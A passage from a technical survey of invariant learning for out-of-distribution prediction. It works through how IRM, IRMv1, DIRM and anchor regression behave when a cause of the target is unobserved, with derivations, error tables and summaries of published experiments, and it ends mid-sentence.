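Invariant learning also assumes that the target depends on its causes in the same way in every environment. The food stamps example breaks this assumption because eligibility rules differ between states, even if a household's record contains everything the rules depend on. If all the training states use one rule and a new state uses another, the difference can't be detected from the training data.

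When the useful inputs are effects of the target, these methods have trouble if the target is more common in some environments than in others. IRM would reject the medical test from the label shift example as unstable, because the probability of disease given a positive result depends on how common the disease is. For this reason, Grunenwald and colleagues require class proportions to be stable across environments when the target causes the text.

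### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

IRMv1 can fail even when the environments are suitable, because its gradient penalty is weaker than the IRM constraint. Kamath and colleagues show this with a two-bit version of the coloured digits. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the shape and differs from Y with probability 0.1. X₂ stands for the colour and differs from Y with probability β. The value of β is 0.2 and 0.25 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

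Let a be the prediction when both bits are +1, and b the prediction when X₁ = +1 and X₂ = −1. Opposite inputs get opposite predictions. An invariant predictor ignores the colour, so a = b, and the best such predictor has a = b = 0.8. For squared error, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment if 𝔼[f(X)²] = 𝔼[f(X)Y], which here becomes

$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b.$$

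Both sides are linear in β, so if the equation holds for two values of β, it holds for all. Adding environments with other values of β therefore rules out no further solutions. Matching the terms in β gives a = b or a + b = 1.25, and the full equation has four solutions: (0, 0), (0.8, 0.8), (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956). The last two use the colour. Of the four, (0.956, 0.294) has the lowest training loss, so IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows.

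| Predictor | a | b | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ → ∞ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loss is half the squared error. (Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but their values of a and b give 0.30.) These figures assume unlimited data, so more data would not help. More environments would change the choice only if they raised the average β above about 0.29.

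All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answer, the sign of X₁, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment. The harm comes from how confident they are. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on digits coloured in this way, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the term 𝔼[f(X)²]. The full IRM constraint requires the average target at each prediction value to equal a fixed number. The scalar version only requires 𝔼[f(X)Y] to equal 𝔼[f(X)²], and both can change together across environments. Huh and Baidya instead propose requiring 𝔼[f(X)Y] to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit example, this average is (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b, which is the same for every β only if a = b. Their guarantee for linear problems still requires more environments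 than spurious dimensions.

Sampling noise can also make the scalar constraint reject the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the exact constraint picks the right predictor, and shifted the flip probabilities by at most 0.005, as a finite sample might. The constraint then left only the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 needs a very large λ to remove a shortcut, but with finite data such a λ can also remove the useful features.

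### Tests on text, tables and images

IRM does well when researchers build the environments to expose a particular shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues used three text collections and three ways for a shortcut to arise: the label produces it, a hidden variable affects both it and the label, or biased selection of examples links the two. They kept the hidden variable's distribution and its effect on the label fixed. In most tests, the shortcut agreed with the label for 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. The test data reversed this relationship. ERM and IRMv1 trained the same linear classifier on a frozen language model, DistilBERT. The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then IRMv1.

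| Source of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data. Its advantage on the reversed data tended to grow with the difference between the environments, and it behaved like ERM when the environments did not differ.

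Each of these tests had a single planted shortcut, the case where two environments are most likely to suffice. A more natural test used biographies, in which gender is correlated with profession. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled them so that the correlation was stronger in one environment than in the other, then reversed it. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%.

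They also inserted actors' names into film reviews, putting one name mostly in positive reviews and another mostly in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

Changes to the penalty have brought smaller gains. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from a version that averages the absolute size of the gradients before squaring, instead of squaring each one first. They then let a second network set λ during training so as to make the penalty as large as possible. They ran each experiment ten times on seven datasets, five of which had environment labels for plain IRM to use. Four of those were classification tasks, with these accuracies in the worst environment:

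| Data | IRM | Total-variation form | With trained λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift over time | 85.6% | 86.2% | 88.8% |
| Smiling faces | 74.1% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| Land cover from satellites | 64.3% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Income | 80.5% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

On the fifth, house prices, the worst squared error fell from 0.64 to 0.56 and then to 0.48. The accuracy gains are about as large as the variation between runs. The comparison also has no ERM baseline, so it shows an improvement over IRM but doesn't test for one over ordinary training.

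Results on standard image benchmarks have been less favourable. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed and found that well-tuned ERM matched the best specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says their comparison covered 14 algorithms on seven image datasets, and attributes most earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

Some newer methods beat ERM on these benchmarks, but IRM does not clearly do so. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for the newer method SAGM. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM when photographs are the unseen style. A change of drawing style alters many features at once,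 and the three training styles may not expose the features that matter.

### Two explanations for failure

An invariant method can do badly because its objective misses a good invariant predictor or because no useful one exists. The coloured digits are an example of the first case. A network trained on grey pictures has an error rate of about 27% whatever the colours, but *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a worst-case error of about 65% for IRM, compared with 95% for ERM. Better environments, another penalty or a different λ could close the gap between IRM and the network trained on grey pictures.

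The food stamps example is a case of the second. No penalty can find one rule that is right for identical households in states that treat them differently. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) points out that even random predictions satisfy the constraint, so satisfying it proves little. Predictions that shrink to a constant as λ grows don't prove that no such rule exists, because sampling noise can have the same effect.

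A more informative check is to hand-pick the features that should be invariant and fit a separate model on them in each environment. If the models agree and predict well, the objective or its tuning is probably at fault. If they disagree by more than sampling error, the target may follow a different rule in each environment or depend on an unobserved variable.

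## The assumption that inputs suffice, and how an unobserved cause breaks it

A rule that seems to differ between environments may be a single rule with a missing input. In the food stamps example, one function could predict correctly in every state if it also took the eligibility rules as input. Invariant learning therefore requires an assumption about the causes that its inputs leave out.

### Sufficiency and invariance

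Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*, state the usual assumption in two parts. They divide the inputs X into invariant features X_I and spurious features. The sufficiency property is

$$Y = g(X_I) + \varepsilon,$$

where g can be any function and ε is random noise. The invariance property is

$$P^{e}(Y\mid X_I) = P^{e'}(Y\mid X_I)\quad\text{for all environments } e, e'.$$

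Sufficiency concerns how the target arises within an environment, whereas invariance compares environments, and either can hold without the other. In the river example, the level equals the rainfall plus independent noise, so sufficiency holds, but invariance fails because the noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Conversely, suppose the probability that a bank approves a loan rises with the applicant's income and is the same at every branch for any given income. Invariance holds, but sufficiency fails because the decision is not a function of income plus independent noise. The noise depends on income, since approval is nearly certain for the richest applicants and close to a coin toss for those in the middle.

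IRM needs only the average of Y given the features to be stable, so it can still use the rainfall.

### Fully and partly informative features

The phrase "random noise" doesn't specify what the noise must be independent of. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) uses an earlier version of the assumption, in which the noise is independent of the whole input X, including the spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the noise be independent of the causal features. A distinction from Ahuja and colleagues shows why this difference matters.

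They call invariant features fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing about the target once these features are known, in any environment:

$$Y \perp X \mid \Phi(X).$$

The features are partly informative if the rest of the input still helps predict the target in at least one environment. People who label photographs of cows look at the animal, so the grass adds nothing about the label once the animal's shape is known. Ahuja and colleagues think most collections labelled by people are like this, except where the object is so blurred that the labellers have to guess from the background. Rainfall is only partly informative about the river's level, because the gauge also picks up the noise in the level.

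In the original coloured digits, shape is partly informative about the label too. The colours are based on the labels after the random flips, so colour carries information about the flips that shape lacks. In another version of the test, where shape is fully informative about the label, IRM's large advantage over ERM disappears.

If the noise is independent of the whole input, the invariant features are fully informative. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* contains a theorem that the predictor 𝔼[Y | Φ(X)] then has the lowest possible worst-case error. For squared error, this follows because the rest of the input adds no information about Y, so 𝔼[Y | Φ(X)] equals 𝔼[Y | X], which is the best predictor in every environment.

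But ERM also estimates 𝔼[Y | X]. With enough data and a flexible model, it finds the same function over the range of inputs covered in training. This fits the results that Ahuja and colleagues collect for linear regression, where both ERM and IRM generalise with fully informative features, but only IRM does with partly informative ones. So the strict version of the assumption mostly describes problems in which invariant learning has little to add. Its advantage comes when the noise affects spurious features but is independent of the invariant ones. The rest of this section uses this weaker version of the assumption.

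### Noise is an unobserved cause

The symbol ε stands for everything that affects the target but is missing from X_I. For the river, that might be evaporation, melting snow and a dam. Invariant learning can still work when a cause is missing, because otherwise it would work only for targets without noise.

Liu and colleagues define an unobserved core variable, U, as one that directly affects the target and is absent from the inputs. They say that such a variable obviously breaks sufficiency, which is too strong if read literally. If U enters the target as an additive term, is independent of X_I and has the same distribution in every environment, it can be counted as part of ε and both properties still hold.

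The trouble starts when U depends on the environment or on the inputs. Suppose the mechanism that produces the target never changes, so that P(Y | X_I, U) is the same in every environment. A model that sees only X_I has to average over the values that U might have:

$$P^e(Y\mid X_I)=\sum_{U} P(Y\mid X_I,U)\;P^e(U\mid X_I).$$

For a continuous U, an integral replaces the sum. The first factor has no superscript e because the mechanism is fixed. The second factor weights each value of U by how common it is among cases with these inputs, and these weights can differ between environments. When they do, the average usually differs too.

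Suppose a region expects 100 flu cases on a day at 5 °C if no new strain is circulating, and 300 if one is. In the first environment a new strain is circulating on 10% of such days, and in the second on 40%. A model that knows only the temperature faces an average of

$$0.9\times100+0.1\times300=120$$

cases in the first environment and 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 300 = 180 in the second. Neither temperature nor the strain has changed its effect on the number of cases.

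Liu and colleagues give similar examples from forecasting: a new disease outbreak, a sudden temperature change and a policy adjustment. Such a variable may be missing from the dataset or fall outside the lookback window, the part of the past series that the model takes as input. They also note that influenza outbreaks are more frequent in winter. If the environments are seasons, U depends on the environment, and the invariance property fails along with sufficiency.

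The food stamps example from Reddy and colleagues is the extreme case. Here U is the set of eligibility rules, and every household in a state faces the same set. P^e(U | X) therefore puts all its weight on one value of U in one state and on a different value in another. For a household that qualifies under the first state's rules but not the second's, the probability of being eligible goes from one to zero.

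Different weights aren't always harmful. If U has an additive effect and becomes more variable, but keeps the same average for every value of the inputs, then the average of Y given the inputs doesn't change. IRM can still work in that case, although the invariance property no longer holds.

### An additive cause, worked through

The smallest useful model has one input and one unobserved cause:

$$Y = X + U,$$

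where X is standard normal in every environment. The average that IRM compares is then

$$\mathbb{E}^e[Y\mid X] = X+\mathbb{E}^e[U\mid X],$$

so the outcome depends on the last term. The calculations below assume two training environments with equal amounts of data, no sampling error, and squared error as the loss.

Let U be standard normal and independent of X in both environments. The last term is then zero, so the best prediction is X. ERM and IRM both learn this predictor, and its error is 1, the variance of U. No method that uses only X can do better. If the variance of U rises to 4 in a new environment, the error also rises to 4, but X is still the best prediction.

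Now suppose U still has variance 1 and is still independent of X, but its mean is 0 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The average of Y given X is then X in the first environment and X + 2 in the second.

No representation Φ satisfies the IRM constraint here. In each environment, averaging 𝔼[Y | Φ(X)] over the inputs gives the mean of Y. The inputs have the same distribution in both environments, so if 𝔼[Y | Φ(X)] were also the same in both, the mean of Y would be too. But the mean is 0 in one environment and 2 in the other. Even a constant representation fails, because the best constant prediction is the mean of Y, which differs between the environments.

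This argument also gives a rough check for real data. If the inputs have the same distribution in two environments but the target's average differs, no function of those inputs has a stable relation to the target.

IRMv1 nevertheless returns an answer. As in the two-bit example from Kamath and colleagues, its penalty is zero if 𝔼[f(X)²] = 𝔼[f(X)Y] in every environment. For a straight line f(X) = a + bX, the two conditions are

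$$a^2+b^2=b \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^2+b^2=b+2a.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = 0, so b is 0 or 1. The line f(X) = X has training errors of 1 and 5, compared with 2 and 6 for f(X) = 0, so IRMv1 with a very large λ selects f(X) = X. ERM averages across the environments and predicts X + 1.

| Rule | Mean of U = 0 (training) | Mean of U = 2 (training) | Mean of U = 4 (test) | Mean of U = −2 (test) |
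|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1: X | 1 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| ERM: X + 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

If U has mean m in a new environment, the error is 1 + m² for IRMv1 and 1 + (m − 1)² for ERM. IRMv1 therefore does better than ERM when m is below 0.5 and worse when m is above 0.5.

IRMv1's two conditions require its predictions to average zero, regardless of the target, so its success at −2 has nothing to do with stability. If 1 is subtracted from every value of Y, which only moves the zero of the scale, IRMv1 learns the same rule as ERM. With the original Y, if X has mean 5 instead of 0, IRMv1 predicts X − 5, with training errors of 26 and 50, while ERM still predicts X + 1, with errors of 2 and 2.

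Arjovsky and colleagues saw a version of this problem. A representation that is always zero has no penalty, but it isn't invariant if the average of Y differs from zero. They expected the training error to rule out such predictors, but left open whether the training error and the penalty together rule out every non-invariant predictor. When λ is large enough, they fail to rule out f(X) = X, which is not invariant.

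V-REx and group DRO avoid this particular mistake. The errors of a line a + bX are equal in the two environments only if a = 1, and the larger of the two errors is also smallest when a = 1, so both methods give the same line as ERM.

More inputs don't necessarily restore invariance. In a similar model from Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, the target is the sum of an observed cause X₁, an unobserved cause U with mean μ_e, and noise. The data also contain a proxy, an observed variable A that carries information about U. In their model A = U − X₁ + noise, and all the variances are 1. The two relevant averages are

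$$\mathbb{E}^e[Y\mid X_1]=X_1+\mu_e,\qquad \mathbb{E}^e[Y\mid X_1,A]=\tfrac12\,(3X_1+A+\mu_e).$$

The proxy A halves the effect of the environment but can't remove it, because A is a noisy measure of U. No subset of the inputs is invariant, so a method that requires invariance can't use any of them.

Zuo and Wang found such a collapse on real data. They predicted a transformed count of hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, and treated each of 730 days as an environment. Invariant causal prediction kept none of the four variables in any of five rounds of testing, so it always predicted a constant. Its mean squared error on held-out days was 47.44, compared with 35.08 for least squares on all four variables.

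The weather data omits much that affects cycling, such as the time of day and whether people are at work. But it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from such causes, because invariant causal prediction also rejects a subset when only the size of the errors varies between environments. With hundreds of environments, a little variation would be enough to reject every subset.

**A changing link to the input.** In the last version, U depends on X:

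$$U = cX + \text{noise},$$

where the noise is standard normal and independent of X, and c is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. In river terms, the operators of an upstream dam release water when it rains in one valley but not in the other. The target is then (1 + c)X plus noise, so the slope on X is 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

For any representation Φ, the average of Y given the features is 2𝔼[X | Φ(X)] in the first environment and 𝔼[X | Φ(X)] in the second. These are equal only if 𝔼[X | Φ(X)] = 0. This holds when Φ is constant or Φ(X) = |X|, and the prediction is then always zero. IRMv1 also predicts zero, since a² + b² would have to equal both 2b and b.

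The zero predictor has an error of 5 in the first environment and 2 in the second. ERM, V-REx and group DRO all give the predictor 1.5X, which has an error of 1.25 in both. IRM discards X only because the size of its effect differs between the environments, even though X raises the target in both.

In a new environment with slope s, the zero predictor has error 1 + s² and the ERM rule has error 1 + (s − 1.5)². The ERM rule has the lower error when s is above 0.75.

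| Slope in the new environment | Zero predictor | ERM: 1.5X |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3.25 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.25 |
| −1 | 2 | 7.25 |

A missing cause does this kind of damage only if its distribution, or its link to the inputs, changes between environments. The dependence of U on X is not enough. If c were 1 in every environment, the slope would be 2 everywhere, and IRM would keep X and predict with an error of 1. That slope would overstate the direct effect of X, which is 1, but this doesn't matter for prediction. Similarly, some of the simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues included a hidden confounder, and IRM still recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM.

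Both changes can happen together. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a hidden confounder has a different average in each environment. The target rises with the input within every environment but falls with it in the pooled data, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. Ordinary regression learned the falling trend, and IRM, V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly. This test is harder than the examples above because the inputs from different environments barely overlapped, which left IRM little to compare.

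### When worst-case protection justifies the loss

A defender of invariant learning can reply that the aim is low error in the worst environment, not low average error, and that a method that protects against bad environments will naturally do worse in good ones. This reply works in the river example, because a jammed gauge can make the ERM rule's error arbitrarily large while the rainfall rule's error stays bounded.

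When a cause is unobserved, how the rules compare depends on which environments are possible. Suppose the link between X and U changes across environments, and its slope in new environments can lie anywhere in some range. The table gives each rule's largest error over that range.

| Range of slopes | Zero predictor | ERM: 1.5X | Best fixed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 (slope 1.5) |
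| 0 to 2 | 5 | 3.25 | 2 (slope 1) |
| −1 to 2 | 5 | 7.25 | 3.25 (slope 0.5) |
| −2 to 2 | 5 | 13.25 | 5 (slope 0) |

The best fixed slope in the worst case is always the midpoint of the range. The zero predictor therefore beats ERM in the worst case only if the midpoint is below 0.75, and it is the best line only if the midpoint is zero. If the largest possible slope is 2, the smallest must be below −0.5 for the zero predictor to beat ERM, so an input that raised the target in both training environments would have to lower it in some new one. This is plausible for the background of a photograph, but much less so for rain and rivers.

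If the slope can be arbitrarily large, the target can vary without limit, and every rule has infinite worst-case error, including the one that always predicts zero. The same is true if the mean of U is unbounded. If that mean stays between −2 and 4, the worst-case error is 10 for ERM and 17 for the rule learned with IRMv1.

The reply is stronger when only the inputs change and the unobserved cause does not. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) study models of the form Y = f(X) + ξ, where ξ contains the effect of the hidden variables and any further noise. ξ can be correlated with X, but it has mean zero and the same distribution in every environment. They prove that the causal function f has the lowest possible worst-case error if at least one of the possible environments makes X independent of the hidden variables. An example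 of such an environment is a trial that assigns doses at random instead of leaving them to a doctor who can see how ill the patient is.

The proof takes two steps. The causal function leaves an error of ξ, so its mean squared error is 𝔼[ξ²] everywhere. Any other function h has, in the environment where X is independent of ξ, an error of

$$\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-h(X))^2\big],$$

which is at least as large. So no other function can have a lower maximum.

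This argument supports the causal function, but IRM may not return it. Suppose again that Y = X + U, where X and U are both standard normal in every environment, and their correlation is 0.5 in one training environment and 0 in the other. The slope of Y on X is 1.5 in the first and 1 in the second, so IRM again allows only the zero predictor. ERM predicts 1.25X.

| Rule | Correlation 0.5 (training) | Correlation 0 (training) | Correlation −0.5 (test) |
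|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ERM: 1.25X | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| IRM: 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The causal rule has the lowest worst-case error of the three, and the zero predictor has the highest. V-REx with a large λ finds the causal rule here, since no other slope has the same error in both training environments, and group DRO finds it too. Both methods succeed because U has the same variance in both environments. They don't handle unobserved causes in general, since they returned 1.5X in the dam example, where the variance of U differs between environments.

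The 2020 paper *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* gives another sufficient condition, called controllability. If an invariant feature satisfies it, the predictor built on that feature solves the worst-case problem, even if the rest of the input is informative in some environments. But the condition requires an invariant feature, and none exists when the average of U changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

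Even the causal function can be too cautious, as the river example showed for mild changes in the gauge. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the user set the size of the shifts to guard against, and one setting gives ordinary least squares. When Zuo and Wang tuned the method on the bike rentals, the result was ordinary least squares every time, so extra protection did not help on those data. However, Christiansen and colleagues show that a rule fitted to a narrow set of expected changes can do worse than the causal function when the actual changes go beyond that set.

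Choosing a method therefore requires a view about what will change. In simulations, Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, find that the causal rule predicts better under strong interventions on the observed variables, while least squares predicts better when the unobserved confounder changes. In the food stamps example, the unobserved confounder changes, because a new state has new eligibility rules. Protecting against changes in household incomes is therefore no reason to discard the household's record.

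## Prediction when a cause of the target is unobserved

When a cause of the target is unobserved, there may be no input whose relation to the target is the same in every environment, but the inputs can still improve predictions. A method that uses these inputs has to rely on something weaker than invariance. It can look for a quantity that stays fixed while the best prediction rule changes, guard only against shifts of a limited size, or try to infer how the unobserved cause varies across environments.

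### Equal gradients instead of zero gradients

IRM requires the gradient of the error with respect to the predictor w to be zero in every environment. For squared error and a linear predictor, this means the errors are uncorrelated with the features. Bellot and van der Schaar point out that the causal rule can't meet this condition when there is a hidden confounder U, because its errors contain the effect of U, which is correlated with the inputs. But if the covariance between U and the inputs is the same in every environment, the causal rule's gradients are equal across environments, though not zero. Their method, derivative invariant risk minimisation (DIRM), therefore looks for a rule with equal gradients.

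Take the model

$$X = U + N, \qquad Y = X + U + \varepsilon,$$

where U and ε are standard normal, and the input noise N has variance v = 1 in one training environment and v = 2 in the other. The causal slope, which is the effect of X on Y with U held fixed, is 1. For a rule bX, the average product of input and error is

$$\mathbb{E}^e[X(Y-bX)] = (2+v)-b\,(1+v),$$

which is the gradient apart from a factor of −2. It is zero at b = 1.5 in the first environment and at b = 1.33 in the second. Among lines through the origin, IRMv1 with a very large λ can therefore accept only b = 0. (If the line may include a constant, IRMv1 also accepts X + 1 and X − 1, which is one more loophole in its scalar penalty.) The two gradients are equal only at b = 1, the causal slope.

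ERM gives the slope 1.4. Its error is 1.36 + 0.16v, where v is the variance of the input noise, while the error of the causal slope is always 2. ERM therefore predicts better until v reaches 4, twice the largest value in training.

DIRM doesn't have to go all the way to the causal slope. Its objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \operatorname{avg}_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(\nabla_w R^e(w\circ\Phi)\big),$$

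where λ = 0 gives ERM. In the example, with Φ(X) = X, the solution is the slope 1 + 1/(2.5 + λ), which falls smoothly from 1.4 towards 1.

Bellot and van der Schaar also prove that the error on a weighted combination of the training environments is at most the sum of the average error, a multiple of the difference in gradients, and a term for differences in the target itself. The weights on the environments may be negative, as in V-REx. The proof assumes a limit on the size of the weights in w. Without such a limit, rescaling Φ and w could shrink the penalty, as it could in IRM.

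The method no longer finds the causal slope if the variance of U differs between the training environments. Suppose that the input noise has variance v = 1 in both, but U has variance 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The gradients are then equal at b = 2. The prediction error of this rule is ε − N, so its mean squared error is 2 whatever the variance of U, and it would do well in new environments that differ in the same way. But if v rises to 9, the mean squared error of this rule rises to 10, while that of the causal slope stays at 2 as long as U has variance 1. The method therefore protects only against the kind of change that the training environments contain, and Bellot and van der Schaar say the same of their guarantees.

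In the earlier versions of Y = X + U where the mean of U or its link to X changes, the difference between the gradients is the same for every linear rule, so the penalty is constant and DIRM returns the ERM rule. This is still better than the zero rule that IRM returns in the dam example.

Bellot and van der Schaar tested DIRM on chest X-rays from two collections, one American and one from Guangzhou in China. The American collection supplied 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases in the two training environments but only 10% in the test data, so a network that had learned to recognise the collection would perform poorly on the test. DIRM's accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 58.6% for IRM, 52.7% for ERM and about 50% for guessing. They also tested the effect of a missing cause more directly by deleting patients' ages from heart failure records, and DIRM was only slightly better than ERM.

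### Adjusting the slope to the new inputs

The shared gradient is itself informative. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, make the assumption behind it explicit: the covariance K between the inputs and the hidden part of the target is the same in training and in use. In the example, each environment then gives one equation,

$$\mathbb{E}^e[XY]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}^e[X^2]+K,$$

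and the two training environments give 3 = 2β + K and 4 = 3β + K. The solution is β = 1 and K = 1. With both numbers known, the best slope in a new environment is β + K/Var(X), and the variance of X can be measured there without any labels. The table gives the errors of the three rules.

| Rule | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 | v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 1.4X | 1.52 | 1.68 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Causal: X | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
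| Slope adjusted to the new inputs | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 1.90 |

The adjusted rule is the best of the three everywhere because it uses the confounder to exactly the extent that the confounder is informative.

The method depends entirely on K staying fixed, though, and unlabelled inputs can't confirm this. Suppose the variance of U rises to 4 while v stays at 1. The variance of X rises to 5, exactly as if v had risen to 4, so the method lowers its slope to 1.2, although the best slope is now 1.8. The adjusted rule has an error of 3.6, compared with 2.6 for ERM. The training data also don't always determine β and K. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) acknowledges this and develops a Bayesian version, which also attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

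### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which lets the user choose how large a shift to guard against, relies on an anchor. This is an observed variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. Rothenhäusler and colleagues split the errors of a linear rule into the part that the anchor can predict and the rest, and penalise the two parts differently. When the anchor is simply the environment label and all environments have equal amounts of data, the objective is

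$$\min_b\ \operatorname{avg}_e \mathrm{Var}^e(Y-b^\top X)+\gamma\,\operatorname{avg}_e\big(\mathbb{E}^e[Y-b^\top X]\big)^2.$$

The first term is the spread of the errors within environments. The second is large if the rule predicts systematically too high in some environments and too low in others. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At γ = 0 it ignores differences between environments, and as γ grows it approaches the instrumental-variables estimate that economists use to measure causal effects.

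An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows what happens in between. In the notation used here, it is

$$X = s + U + N, \qquad Y = X + 2U + \varepsilon,$$

where U, N and ε are standard normal and the environment sets s to +1 or −1. A rule bX has an average error of ±(1 − b) in the two environments. Minimising the objective gives the slope

$$b = 1+\frac{2}{2+\gamma}.$$

The table gives the mean squared error of four such rules in new environments with different values of s.

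| γ | Slope | s = 0 | s = 1 (training) | s = 1.8 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 19.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 5.33 |
| ∞ (causal) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At a moderate shift of 1.8, the rule with γ = 5 predicts better than both least squares and the causal slope. The causal slope predicts better than least squares only when the shift exceeds 2, and better than the rule with γ = 5 only when it exceeds about 3.5.

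Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, the objective exactly equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts. With one shifting input, as here, the set contains all shifts up to √γ times the size of those in training. With several, the set is an ellipsoid whose shape is determined by the training shifts and whose size is determined by γ. Someone who expects the next hospital to differ about twice as much as the present ones do can therefore set γ = 4.

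The guarantee also holds when the environments shift U or Y directly, but a large γ then no longer leads to the causal slope. Suppose the environment sets the mean of U to +1 or −1 and X = U + N, with Y as before. The slope now goes from 2 at γ = 0 to 3 as γ grows, although the causal slope is still 1. The slope of 3 is the right one for prediction under these shifts, because its errors don't contain U and its mean squared error is therefore 5 however far U shifts. The causal slope has a mean squared error of 5 + 4t² when the mean of U is t. In a similar example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues find that the causal slope does worse than every other rule they compare, at every size of shift.

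A large γ recovers the causal slope only if the environment is a valid instrument. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable-Driven Domain Generalization with Unobserved Confounders*, list the three conditions: the instrument must be related to X, affect Y only through X, and be independent of U. The last condition fails when the environments shift U. That failure matters for estimating the effect of X on Y, but not much for prediction alone.

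The anchor regression penalty depends only on the average error in each environment, so changes in variance alone do not affect it. In the earlier example with input noise of variance 1 or 2, every rule bX has an average error of zero in both environments. The penalty is therefore zero, and the method returns the ERM slope of 1.4 for every γ. Anchor regression also does not help if the mean of U shifts without affecting the inputs, since no slope on X can compensate for that shift.

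The ellipsoid also excludes shifts in directions that did not vary in training. If two inputs always moved together in training, it contains no environment in which they move separately, however large γ is. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies test shifts that combine directions seen in training with new ones. For these shifts, the training data may not determine how large the worst-case error is.

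Rare shifts cause a more practical difficulty. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example where 90% of the data come from environments that shift one input by 1 in either direction, and 10% from environments that shift another input by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so ordinary anchor regression treats them alike. Protecting against the rare shift requires γ = 10, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, although none occurred. Londschien instead averages the squared mean errors over only the worst-affected fraction of environments. If that fraction is a tenth, γ = 1 is enough to protect against the rare shift. Unlike group DRO, the method doesn't give an environment more weight merely because its target is noisy.

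The practical benefit of all this is less clear. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the method to patient records from several intensive-care databases, for example to predict creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. The gains were largest for the databases that differed most from the training data, as the theory predicts. But they were much smaller than the differences in error between databases, most of which remained under anchor regression.

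### Proxies for the missing cause

The power output of a dam's turbines shows roughly how much water the dam is releasing into the river. A method that predicts the river's level only from its causes would discard power output, because generating power doesn't raise the river, but that would be a mistake if nobody had recorded the releases.

Consider again the version of Y = X + U in which U has variance 1 and a mean μ_e of 0 in one environment and 2 in the other, while X is standard normal and independent of U. Now add a proxy A = U + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25. The average of Y given both inputs is

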